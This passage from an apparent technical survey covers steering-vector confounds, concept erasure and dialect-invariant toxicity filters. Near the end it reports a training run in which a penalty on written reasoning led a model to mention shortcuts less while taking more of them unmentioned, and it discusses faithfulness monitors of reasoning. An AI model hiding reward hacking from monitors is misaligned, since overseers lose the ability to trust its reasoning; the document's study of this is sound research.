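Removing the topic also removes part of the target effect if the two directions overlap. Let t and c be vectors of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The model's target behaviour depends on the activations through their dot product with t, and the confound depends on them through their dot product with c. A push of t then raises the target readout by 1 and the confound readout by cos θ. Projection subtracts the overlap:

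w = t − (cos θ) c

The new vector w leaves the confound readout unchanged, because c · w = 0. It changes the target readout by t · w = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ, and its length is sin θ.

If the cosine is 0.6, projection leaves a vector of length 0.8 with 64% of the target effect. Dividing this vector by 0.64 restores the full effect and increases its length to 0.8 / 0.64 = 1.25. In general, the required length is 1/sin θ. No shorter vector orthogonal to c has the full effect, because any such vector u satisfies t · u = w · u, which is at most sin θ times the length of u.

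| Cosine between target and confound | Target effect left after projection | Length of push that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 |
| 1 | 0% | None is long enough |

If the steering direction overlaps with the removed direction, steering requires a longer push, and it is impossible only if the two coincide. The extra length is small for moderate overlaps. But long pushes move the activations away from those the model normally produces, and the text deteriorates.

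Small overlaps can also add up. If several confounds are perpendicular to each other, sin²θ is 1 minus the sum of their squared cosines with the target. Ten such confounds, each with a cosine of 0.3, together require a push about 3.2 times as long, and an eleventh raises the factor to 10.

The calculation explains why a comparison at a fixed α can make a cleaned vector look weak. Xenos and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each vector to length 1 after projection and trying a range of strengths.

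### Finding the confound without labelling it

Projection requires someone to know what the confound is and label examples of it. Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering, which uses the examples of other concepts instead. They assume that a direction along which many other concepts vary probably represents topic or style.

Let δ_c be the displacement of concept c's mean activation from the average of all the concept means, and Σ_c the covariance of its examples. The method computes a scatter matrix for each concept, and then a contrast for the target concept t:

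S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

A = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts)

The target's examples vary much more than those of other concepts along the leading eigenvectors of A. The steering vector is the projection of δ_t onto the first k of these eigenvectors. Computing it takes one eigendecomposition and doesn't require training or an adversary.

The weight r strongly affects how much of the topic remains in the resulting vector. Suppose that one coordinate carries the concept and another the topic, and that the target's displacement is (1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the topic. The target's examples have a variance of 0.2 in the concept coordinate and 0.4 in the topic coordinate. The other concepts cover many topics, and their average scatter in the same two coordinates is 0.2 and 5. With k = 1, the resulting vector's cosine with the topic is 0.56 when r = 1 and 0.04 when r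 = 10.

In the planted-topic test, the method scored 0.543 without topic labels, 88% of its score on the natural mix, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic. In the main experiments, it beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, it scored 0.78 with Llama and 0.84 with Gemma, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.97 and 1.03.

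Removing shared variation does not account for all of these gains. Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r for each concept, and the best r was 0 for three of the seven emotions on Llama, which turns off the penalty for shared variation. With r fixed at 1 and k at 32, the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

Cleaner vectors still had side effects. In a blind study with 23 raters, the method scored 1.01 on AxBench concepts, against 0.50 for the next best, but raters found its answers less fluent than unsteered text for 33% of the instructions and less relevant for 41%. When the researchers counted only text that an automated judge rated at least 1.6 out of 2 for both fluency and relevance, the method's gain over no steering fell from 404% to 91%, compared with 87% for steering with ordinary principal components. Only 11 of the 50 concepts met that standard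 under every method, so the last comparison is rough.

### Removing a direction from the activations

A different remedy leaves the vector alone and deletes the attribute from the activations. If r̂ is a vector of length 1 along the difference between two groups' means, ablation replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

*No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) applied this to classifiers, not to text generation. It computed the difference between the means of an over-represented and an under-represented group within one class, such as landbirds photographed on land and on water. Ablating this difference makes the two groups' means equal at the layer where it was computed, which is a weak, linear version of conditional invariance.

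They compared deleting one direction everywhere with deleting a separate direction at each layer and position. In the face datasets, the classifiers predict blond hair in CelebA, where gender is the unwanted attribute, and gender in UTKFace, where age is the unwanted attribute. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy and then the average accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | No ablation | One direction | Separate directions |
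|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, landbird vector | 62.5, 89.4 | 76.5, 94.1 | 84.0, 92.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8, 94.9 | 64.8, 94.2 | 62.2, 93.5 |
| UTKFace, male vector | 74.3, 84.5 | 79.7, 88.2 | 51.0, 74.4 |

Deleting one direction raised the worst group's accuracy in all three datasets and lowered average accuracy little or not at all. Deleting many directions lowered the worst group's accuracy on UTKFace by 23 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the drop. Age and gender directions may overlap at some layers, so that each deletion also weakens the gender signal, which a frozen classifier cannot restore. A method that retrains the network to improve accuracy on its worst group reached 91.4% for that group on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, so ablation left much of the bias in place.

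They also report a gain on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, but the figures are unusable because the baseline is the same as CelebA's and one worst-group accuracy exceeds the corresponding average.

### Matching the statistics of two groups

Affine steering, which Singh and colleagues formalised in 2024, moves one group's activations so that their statistics match another's. Mean matching adds the difference between the group means. A fuller version also matches the covariances:

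h′ = μ₁ + M(h − μ₀), with M chosen so that MΣ₀Mᵀ = Σ₁

In one dimension, if the source group has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other group has mean 5 and standard deviation 3, the map is h′ = 5 + 3(h − 2). The map does not remove differences beyond the mean and covariance. In the earlier example of two groups with the same mean and mean square, the map changes nothing, and a probe that uses fourth powers still separates them perfectly.

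Matching more statistics can also lower accuracy on other tasks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compared matching means alone with matching both means and covariances. It used each map to convert BERT representations of women's biographies to men's, then passed the results to frozen classifiers. With both maps, the gender classifier predicted "male" more than 99.8% of the time. Profession accuracy was 78.2% after matching means alone but 74.0% after matching covariances too, perhaps because the second map also stretches directions that the profession classifier uses.

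### Decoding an erased representation with a new attribute

Simai and colleagues' own eraser steers by giving its decoder d a new attribute value a′ in place of the true value a. If the encoder maps an activation h to e(h), the steered activation is d(e(h), a′). On the same biographies, the method achieved 99.9% conversion and 78.2% profession accuracy, about as good as mean matching.

Generating text is harder, because small reconstruction errors accumulate from token to token. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, replacing each final-layer activation with d(e(h), a′) raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the unsteered model finds the text, from 3.44 to 2,807. Simai and colleagues therefore add only the change that the decoder predicts:

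h′ = h + β [d(e(h), a′) − d(e(h), a)]

They steered the model away from toxic language on 1,000 held-out prompts and generated 20 tokens for each. Stronger steering also takes the text off topic, so they compared methods at similar topicality, the similarity between prompt and continuation.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Mean matching | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
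| Adding a fixed vector | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| Matching mean and covariance | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Decoder, β = 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Matching mean and covariance, stronger | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Decoder, β = 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

The decoder's advantage is small, and every method that lowers toxicity also makes the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. In a gender-steering test on a Llama model, the decoder with β = 1 favoured words of the requested gender in 89.5% of cases, with a perplexity of 2.46. Adding a fixed vector did so in 92.6% of cases, with a perplexity of 2.36, although its text kept three words of the original gender and the decoder's kept none.

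The version that generates fluent text also gives up the erasure, because it keeps the whole of h and so doesn't force the attribute through the encoder that removes it. Simai and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxicity after the full replacement, and it was 77.1% accurate, compared with 86.8% on unmodified activations and 50% by chance. Matching mean and covariance gave 71.3%, but inverting the map raised the probe's accuracy to 84.9%. They did not run this test on the version that generates fluent text.

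Steering can also be imprecise even when a classifier scores it as perfect. In the simulation described earlier, where the remaining content depended on the attribute, a classifier assigned all the converted vectors to the requested value at every strength of dependence. But the mean squared error against the known correct answer rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as the dependence strengthened, compared with about 1.5 when the vectors were left unconverted.

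Training against an adversary could replace the dependence penalty in this design. Simai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Shaham and colleagues that uses an adversary (discriminator) to encourage the independence. But Simai and colleagues use a direct measure of dependence, and the other methods in these comparisons use averages, covariances, projections or rotations. Because none of these methods trains an adversary, their results are evidence about removing confounds from steering, not about adversarial invariance in the strict sense.

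### When the invariance theorems apply to steering

The base-rate theorem applies to outputs computed from an invariant representation. Suppose a model should refuse 40% of questions about chemistry and 5% of questions about cooking. If every activation that influences the answer has the same distribution for both topics, the model must refuse the same share of each, so its joint error is at least 0.35. Erasing topic to make refusals "content-neutral" leads to this loss. If the target is a formal tone, which is equally appropriate for both topics, the bound is zero.

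After an edit at a single layer, a language model's later layers can still recover the topic by attending to earlier tokens that the edit did not touch. Simai and colleagues therefore intervene at the final layer. Making one activation invariant forces the loss only if the answer depends on that activation alone.

Adding a fixed vector v to every activation does not make the activations invariant to topic. Anyone who knows v can subtract it, so the total variation distance between the topics' activations stays the same, and so does the lower bound on the joint error. This holds whether or not the engineer has removed the unwanted attribute from v. An adversary that predicts topic from the steered activations therefore cannot help choose v, because its best possible accuracy is the same for every v. Adversarial training needs an edit that depends on the activation, or an adversary that judges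 the generated text.

A steering vector with no topic component can still change behaviour unevenly across topics. Suppose the model refuses when a score exceeds zero, and that harmless chemistry questions score −0.5 and cooking questions −3. Adding a vector that raises every score by 1 makes the model refuse all of the chemistry questions and none of the cooking questions, because the chemistry questions started closer to the threshold.

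In the toxicity experiment, the theorem limits how accurately topic can be predicted after toxicity is completely erased. A prompt's topic, assigned from 20 clusters, predicted whether the prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy. Toxic and non-toxic prompts were equally common, so their topic distributions differ by a total variation of at least 0.43. A topic classifier therefore cannot exceed about 79% accuracy on a representation with no information about toxicity. The classifier reached only 52% on untouched activations, so this limit did not constrain the methods in practice.

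### Different vectors with the same effect

In the linear calculation, every vector u with t · u = 1 raises the target readout equally, so the target effect does not determine a unique vector. Removing a confound means choosing one that also has c · u = 0.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, that very different vectors produce the same output. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then for small pushes v and v + v₀ have the same effect:

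J(v + v₀) = Jv

The algebra is correct, but J changes with the prompt, so v₀ has to satisfy the condition for every prompt. Models also have more possible tokens than activation coordinates, so J may have no exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from the spread of activations over 200 prompts. Once centred, these activations span at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the estimate would be large however the model used the other dimensions.

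The main test adds random vectors perpendicular to v and uses classifiers to compare the steered texts on five traits, including formality and sentiment. With ten random vectors, the average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. A further test compared three sets of prompts. On prompts of the same kind as those used to build the vector, differences reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

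The model's raw output scores did change. For truthfulness on Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector moved them by a distance of 118, while steering with v had moved them by 113. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that such shifts are 27% to 53% smaller than the distance between the scores under v and under a random vector of the same length. But replacing v with a random vector is a change √2 times as long as adding a perpendicular one, so the ratio of the two shifts should be about 0.71 if perpendicular directions affect the scores as much as other directions do. The ratios on Qwen ranged from 0.67 to 0.73.

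The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that vectors that score the same on a trait classifier may differ in their other effects. It may then be possible to choose a vector without the confound, but a score for the target trait cannot confirm that the confound is gone.

### Vectors that detect a concept and promote its opposite

Projection relies on a concept affecting the output through the same direction in which it shows up. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many exceptions. They studied attention heads, the components of a layer that gather information from other tokens, in three models, with five concepts including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. For each head they computed the usual difference of means between positive and negative examples, kept the vectors that separated the two well, and steered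 with each one.

In all 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues found steering vectors that reliably had the opposite of the intended effect. One vector in Qwen separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, yet steering the model more strongly along it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often. Because the researchers selected the three strongest cases in each combination, the results show that such vectors occur across models and concepts, but not what share of all vectors they make up.

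Inversion can arise even when heads detect a topic perfectly. Suppose two heads produce signals *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 when the topic is present and 0 otherwise, and the topic's influence on the text is 2*b* − *a*. When the topic is present, its influence is 1. Increasing *a* reduces that influence, and setting *a* to 0 raises it to 2, so an engineer who finds the topic in the first head and removes it there makes the text more about the topic.

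The sign of a steering vector's effect can often be predicted without generating text. Torop and colleagues steer one head and check whether the heads in later layers that detect the concept respond as if it were present or absent. The direction of this response correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors as regular or inverted. They then took a standard method that steers many heads at once and flipped the vectors that had a negative response. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by up to 138%. All three exceptions were on Qwen. They did not test affine or nonlinear steering.

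It is therefore risky to choose which layer to steer by how well a classifier detects the concept there. Islam and colleagues choose the layer for their debiasing vector this way, but they also check the generated text for stereotypes. It is just as necessary to check the text for the influence of a confound such as topic. A probe can find a direction that carries the topic, and projection can remove that direction from the steering vector, but this may not reduce the topic's influence on the text.

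## Safety filters made invariant to dialect, language or topic

A safety filter labels every message, so its mistakes are easier to count than a steered model's. The usual measure of unfairness to a dialect is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter flags. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, this rate was 46% for tweets in African American English and 9% for tweets in white-aligned English, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022). Sabadin and colleagues describe another 2019 study, in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. All five classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

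Closing a gap in false-positive rates need not reduce accuracy, since a perfect filter has a false-positive rate of zero in both dialects. The theorems describe the loss of accuracy that arises when engineers try to close the gap by hiding the dialect from Z altogether.

### The adversarial filter of 2020

Xia and colleagues made an early attempt at such a filter. They trained it on two collections of tweets, 100,000 from Founta and colleagues and 25,000 from Davidson and colleagues. Both have labels for hateful tweets and for a milder category, called "abusive" in the first and "offensive" in the second.

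The encoder and task classifier first trained without an adversary until they stopped improving. Then the adversary trained for two passes through the data, the encoder and classifier trained for two, and this cycle ran ten times. An earlier study had found this procedure effective when the same words help predict both the target and the unwanted attribute.

Xia and colleagues tested on the tweets in African American English from each collection and on 20,000 tweets by users whom a demographic model associated with African Americans. They assumed that none of these 20,000 were toxic, so any flag counted as a false positive. To check this assumption, they searched for 20 hate-speech terms, which appeared in about 2% of the 20,000 tweets and about 20% of those in the labelled collections.

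The table gives false-positive rates in per cent, without and with the adversary.

| Training collection | Test tweets | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Same collection | 20.94, 17.69 | 3.23, 2.60 |
| Founta | Presumed harmless | 16.44, 14.29 | 5.03, 4.52 |
| Davidson | Same collection | 38.27, 42.59 | 0.70, 2.06 |
| Davidson | Presumed harmless | 23.68, 24.34 | 0.28, 0.83 |

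On the Founta tweets, the adversary removed about a seventh of the false positives in the milder category. Overall accuracy fell from 81.18% to 80.27%, but the F1 score, which gives rare categories more weight here, rose slightly.

On the Davidson tweets, all four false-positive rates rose. Xia and colleagues note that annotators had marked 97% of the test tweets in African American English as toxic, which left only 49 non-toxic tweets on which the filter could improve. That may explain the first of the two rows, but not the second, where the number of presumed harmless tweets classified as hateful rose from about 56 to about 166. If the training tweets were as skewed as the test tweets, the classifier had almost no harmless examples in African American English to learn from, and adversarial training cannot add any.

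Xia and colleagues do not report false-positive rates for other tweets. A filter that flagged fewer tweets in every dialect would also produce the improvement in the first two rows, so the results do not show that the gap between dialects narrowed. Using several adversaries hid the dialect better but did not reliably lower the false-positive rate.

### Less leakage is not the same as fewer false positives

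Later tests mostly measured leakage. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) returned to the Founta collection and trained BERT, a much larger encoder, against five adversaries at once. Accuracy went from 82.0% to 81.9%. A newly trained probe's balanced accuracy at predicting dialect fell from 93.0% to 84.5%, so most of the recoverable dialect information remained.

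Training fewer weights sometimes hid dialect better. When Hauzenberger and colleagues froze BERT and trained only small added layers against the adversaries, the probe's accuracy was 65.6% and the filter's was 80.5%. Their own method removes dialect through a separate set of changes to at most 1% of the model's weights, which a user can switch on or off. The probe's accuracy was 66.0% when they trained these changes after the filter and 75.4% when they trained both together. These figures are rough because results on this collection varied by up to about 4 points between runs.

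These numbers don't measure how many harmless tweets the filter flagged. Hauzenberger and colleagues judge fairness "through blindness", meaning by whether the representation conceals the attribute, not by how the filter treats each dialect. Some of the leakage may also be unavoidable, because annotators marked 71% of the African American English tweets in the Founta test set as toxic and may have marked a smaller share of the others.

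### Dialect bias in current filters

Dialect still affects filters in use today. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested three filters that screen prompts for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five other dialects. To check the rewrites, they translated every prompt back and confirmed that its meaning and toxicity had hardly changed.

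The filters failed in different ways:

- NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. For Jamaican English the rate fell to about 8%.
- LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, flagged 37.3% of the harmful prompts in the standard version and 52.4% in African American English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but these flags are correct, and the larger failure is on the standard prompts.
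- OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30.0% of the harmful prompts in the standard version and 26.9% in African American English. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in Standard German, and fewer in Egyptian than in Modern Standard Arabic.

Unfamiliar spelling, rather than dialect itself, might explain such differences. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until their embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. The typos did not have the same effect as dialect, and differences of up to 28 percentage points remained after subtracting the effect of the typos.

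Every prompt in this test appears in every dialect, so the base-rate gap is zero and the measured bias comes entirely from the filters and their training.

NSFW-T's scores also show why matching averages may not be enough. In African American English, its toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.13 on harmful prompts and 0.14 on harmless ones. Subtracting a constant for that dialect would remove most of the average shift. In Chicano English, the score rose by only 0.05 on harmful prompts but 0.23 on harmless ones. Subtracting the average rise of about 0.14 would leave harmless prompts 0.09 too high and harmful ones 0.09 too low. The dialects would then have the same average score, but the filter would still treat their harmless messages differently.

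Kim and colleagues reduced the bias without an adversary. When they retrained the NSFW-T architecture on the same number of prompts, split equally among the six varieties of English, the dialect penalty disappeared. Because balanced data are hard to collect for minority dialects, they also tried keeping an unbalanced training set and drawing each batch equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of dialect and label. This gave most of the benefit of a more complex method that minimises the loss in the worst group.

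A likely reason is that dialect carries no information about harm in such batches, so using it as a clue does not lower the loss in ordinary training. The encoder does not have to remove dialect from the representation, and a probe may still be able to detect it there.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, show a related bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that these models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English than on matched texts in mainstream English, and frequently gave the African American English version a lower score.

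### Filters that react to the group under discussion

The unwanted attribute can also be a topic, such as the group that a message mentions. A 2018 study cited by Sabadin and colleagues found that words for identities become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They found that the services often treated words such as "black" as evidence of hate speech. The services flagged too much counter-speech, which quotes or echoes hate speech to oppose it, and too many slurs that members of the insulted group had reclaimed. They also missed hate speech that used coded language without naming a group.

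Hiding the group from the representation would address only some of these errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate-speech classifiers. One, GLM, flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When the same sentences were used with different groups substituted, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. The gap in the first comparison therefore came partly from differences in the sentences used for each group.

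Another model, MiniMax, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 examples of counter-speech. These errors were spread evenly across groups, so an adversary trained to identify the group would not detect them. But differences in how much hate speech the models missed remained after the substitution.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder problem because whether they are hateful depends on who uses them. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dialect can be useful evidence in such cases. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so this information reduced the error that an adversarial filter is supposed to correct.

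In principle, an invariant filter can still benefit from this evidence if its encoder uses the dialect to work out what a word means and passes on only the meaning. But if a human or model labels the training data without taking the dialect into account, the filter will learn the wrong meaning, and adversarial training cannot correct the error.

### Why rare harms hide the cost

Harmful messages are rare on a live platform. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that they make up no more than 3% of tweets. When they are this rare, the lower bound on joint error can be tiny while the filter becomes nearly useless.

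Suppose that 1% of messages in the first group and 0.1% in the second are harmful. If the filter must flag the same share of messages in both groups, its joint error is at least 0.009. This looks negligible next to the minimum of 0.20 for base rates of 30% and 10%, but recall (the share of harmful messages that the filter flags) and precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) are better measures of the damage.

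Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of harmful messages in the two groups, and let p be the share of messages the filter flags in each group.

1. In the first group, the correctly flagged messages make up at most a share p of all messages, and the harmful ones make up r₀. Recall there is therefore at most p / r₀.
2. In the second group, the correctly flagged messages make up at most a share r₁ of all messages, and the flagged ones make up p. Precision there is therefore at most r₁ / p.
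3. Multiplying the two removes p:

(recall in the first group) × (precision in the second group) ≤ r₁ / r₀ = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

This limit follows arithmetically from the definitions of recall and precision; it is not a published finding. It holds for every filter that flags an equal share of each group, however large the model or its training set.

| Share flagged in both groups | Highest recall in the first group | Highest precision in the second group | Lowest joint error |
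|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No flags | 0.011 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100% | 0.009 |
| 0.3% | 30% | 33% | 0.009 |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 0.009 |

With a million messages in each group, the first group contains 10,000 harmful ones and the second 1,000. A filter that flags 0.1% of each group misses at least 9,000 harmful messages in the first. A filter that flags 1% of each can catch every harmful message, but it must flag at least 9,000 harmless ones in the second. At best, either filter has a joint error (the sum of the two groups' error rates) of 0.009, compared with 0.011 for a filter that never flags anything.

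The floor on joint error depends on the difference between the base rates, while the limit on the product of recall and precision depends on the ratio of the base rates. For base rates of 30% and 10%, this product can be as high as one third, even though the floor on joint error is 22 times higher than in the rare case.

If the filter flags different shares p₀ and p₁ of the two groups, the same steps give:

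(recall in the first group) × (precision in the second group) ≤ (r₁ / r₀) · (p₀ / p₁)

A perfect filter flags a share of the first group ten times as large as the share it flags of the second, which raises the limit to 1. The absolute difference between the shares is only 0.9 percentage points. A probe could use the filter's verdicts to identify the group with a balanced accuracy of 50.45%, and for groups of equal size the verdicts would contain about 0.003 bits of information about group membership.

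An engineer therefore cannot use a probe to detect whether the filter has suffered this loss. In a test on 10,000 messages, sampling error would hide the difference between 50% and 50.45%. Recall and precision in each group, and the ratio between the flagged shares, are more informative. An adversary also gains little from the 0.003 bits, so adversarial training with a moderate penalty weight may leave the difference in flag rates alone, but a very large penalty weight or a hard requirement of equal rates would not.

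Because harmful messages are rare, dataset builders search for them with keywords and similar rules. Garg and colleagues explain that this can create false correlations between words and toxicity. A collection in which 71% of the tweets in one dialect are labelled toxic also differs greatly from a platform where at most 3% are harmful. If an adversary makes Z marginally invariant on such a collection, the filter can still flag unequal shares of each group's messages on the platform, because harmful and harmless messages occur there in different proportions.

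### Equal error rates instead of equal flag rates

The limit of 0.1 disappears if the filter must have the same recall and the same false-positive rate in both groups, instead of flagging the same share of each. Conditional invariance guarantees these equal error rates, and a perfect filter has them.

An imperfect filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 0.1% of harmless ones in both groups has a joint error of about 0.003, a third of the minimum possible when flag rates must be equal. Its recall in the first group times its precision in the second is 0.43, more than four times the limit under that constraint.

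Precision still differs, at about 90% in the first group and 47% in the second. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead, more than nine in ten flags in the second group would be wrong. Equal error rates avoid the loss that equal flag rates impose, but the filter still needs a very low false-positive rate to be useful when harm is rare.

Training the adversary only on harmless messages targets part of this goal directly. The encoder is then penalised only for revealing dialect among those messages, and success would equalise false-positive rates across dialects. Xia and colleagues wanted to improve these rates, but they trained their adversary on harmful and harmless tweets together, which targets marginal invariance instead.

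Equalising recall requires harmful examples from both groups. Ten thousand randomly chosen messages from the second group would contain only about ten harmful ones, too few to train an adversary or measure recall reliably. Tests such as that of Kim and colleagues avoid this shortage by using harmful examples written for the purpose, with the drawback that the text does not come from users.

### When the labels are wrong

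Both requirements depend on which messages count as harmful, and in practice annotators decide that. If they mark too many messages in one dialect as harmful, part of the measured gap in base rates comes from labeling error.

Suppose 10% of messages in each of two dialects are truly harmful. Annotators label the first dialect correctly, but in the second they also mark another 20% of all messages as harmful when they are harmless. The labeled base rates are then 10% and 30%, so by the theorem an invariant filter must have a joint error of at least 0.20, measured against the labels.

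| What the filter flags | Joint error against the labels | True joint error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the annotators marked | 0 | 0.20 |
| The truly harmful 10% in each dialect | 0.20 | 0 |
| The truly harmful 10% in the first dialect, and 10% in the second that annotators marked by mistake | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The filter in the first row flags 22% of the harmless messages in the second dialect, yet measured against the labels it looks perfect and satisfies equal error rates. The filter in the second row makes no mistakes but looks much worse by the same measure. The accuracy that invariance appears to sacrifice here is therefore not a real loss.

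The third row shows the limit of that argument. Marginal invariance equalizes flag rates, which determines how many messages the filter flags in the second dialect but not which ones, so the number of flags can be right while the verdicts are still wrong. The last two filters match the labels equally often, so the training data give no reason to prefer the correct one.

If labelling errors explain only part of the gap in harm rates between the dialects, invariance still forces some real errors. Suppose that 15% of messages in the second dialect are harmful, but 30% are labelled harmful. The minimum joint error calculated from the labels is then 0.20, while the true minimum is 0.05. Measuring the real gap requires relabelling a sample with better information about context, and Xia and colleagues note that relabelling whole datasets is slow and expensive.

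The evidence suggests that the labels include both false positives and false negatives. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on such labels would silence some speakers of African American English and fail to protect them from abuse. Changing the share of messages flagged in each dialect would not fix the failure to detect abuse, which depends on what a message says about a group rather than its dialect.

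Label errors also distort the measured false-positive rate, which is calculated only from messages that annotators marked as harmless. If they wrongly mark a harmless tweet as toxic, the calculation leaves it out, even though a filter trained on similar labels will probably flag it. Xia and colleagues therefore regard their rates on the labelled collections as lower bounds. Their 20,000 presumed harmless tweets avoid the problem because no annotator judged them.

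### Detectors that read activations

Some detectors read a language model's internal activations as well as, or instead of, its text. Such a detector can be trained adversarially to ignore where the activations came from. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues tried this in *SIFT* (October 2026) with a detector that checks whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that the steps the model writes out before answering reflect the computation that produced the answer.

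SIFT tracks activations across layers and reasoning steps. It measures, among other things, how quickly they change and how early they point to the final answer, and a neural network turns these measurements into a verdict. Training penalises information specific to one environment in two ways. It uses the domain-adversarial penalty of Ganin and colleagues, and invariant risk minimisation, which favours a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

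Mohammad and colleagues tested the detectors on pairs of reasoning traces. Some pairs differed only in something irrelevant, such as the wording or the language, so the detector's verdict should stay the same. Others differed in whether the reasoning was faithful, so the verdict should change. The second kind is necessary because a detector that always gave the same verdict would pass every test of the first kind. The full test covered 14,996 traces from eight models.

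SIFT gave inconsistent verdicts 64% less often than the best single existing detector, and its overall score was 0.72, compared with 0.67. But more than 80% of the inconsistency came from random variation between runs rather than from changes of environment. Averaging four runs of an ordinary detector raised its score to 0.71 without any invariance training. When SIFT and such an ensemble gave verdicts on equal shares of the traces, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

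The inconsistency caused by changed environments was 0.074 for SIFT and 0.050 for one existing detector, so the invariance penalties did not give SIFT an advantage on the problem they were meant to solve. SIFT also gave no verdict on 51% of traces to keep its error guarantee, which would leave about half of a monitored model's reasoning unchecked.

Training on three or four models at once raised the AUC on unfamiliar models to 0.65 and narrowed the gap with familiar models from 0.18 to 0.14. Invariant risk minimisation contributed most to this gain, and the adversarial penalty contributed less than the network's design.

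Rewording a trace does not change the correct verdict, so requiring a detector to give both versions the same verdict does not reduce its accuracy. Models, however, may have different base rates of unfaithful reasoning, and earlier work that Mohammad and colleagues review found large differences between model families. If an adversary removed all information about which model produced a trace, the detector would have to report the same rate of unfaithful reasoning for every model, which would make it useless for comparing them.

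Detectors that rely on written reasoning are vulnerable to a different kind of training pressure. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute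 to any released model. The penalty also acted on the model's text, not its representations, and no adversary tried to recover anything from its activations, so the theorems about invariance neither predict nor explain the result.

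## Deleting concepts from image generators

Companies that offer text-to-image generators sometimes want to stop a model from drawing a particular thing, such as a living artist's style, a trademarked character or nudity. The aim is that no prompt produces the concept. Unlike with the filters and erasers above, it doesn't matter whether a probe can still find the concept in a representation. Deletion can also make pictures of other things worse, rather than lowering accuracy on a single target Y. For example, a model that no longer draws horses may also draw worse donkeys.

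Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Cross-attention layers carry information from the prompt into the image at each step. Some deletion methods change the model's weights, while others alter only the prompt's embedding or the activations during generation.

### A lower bound from overlapping concepts

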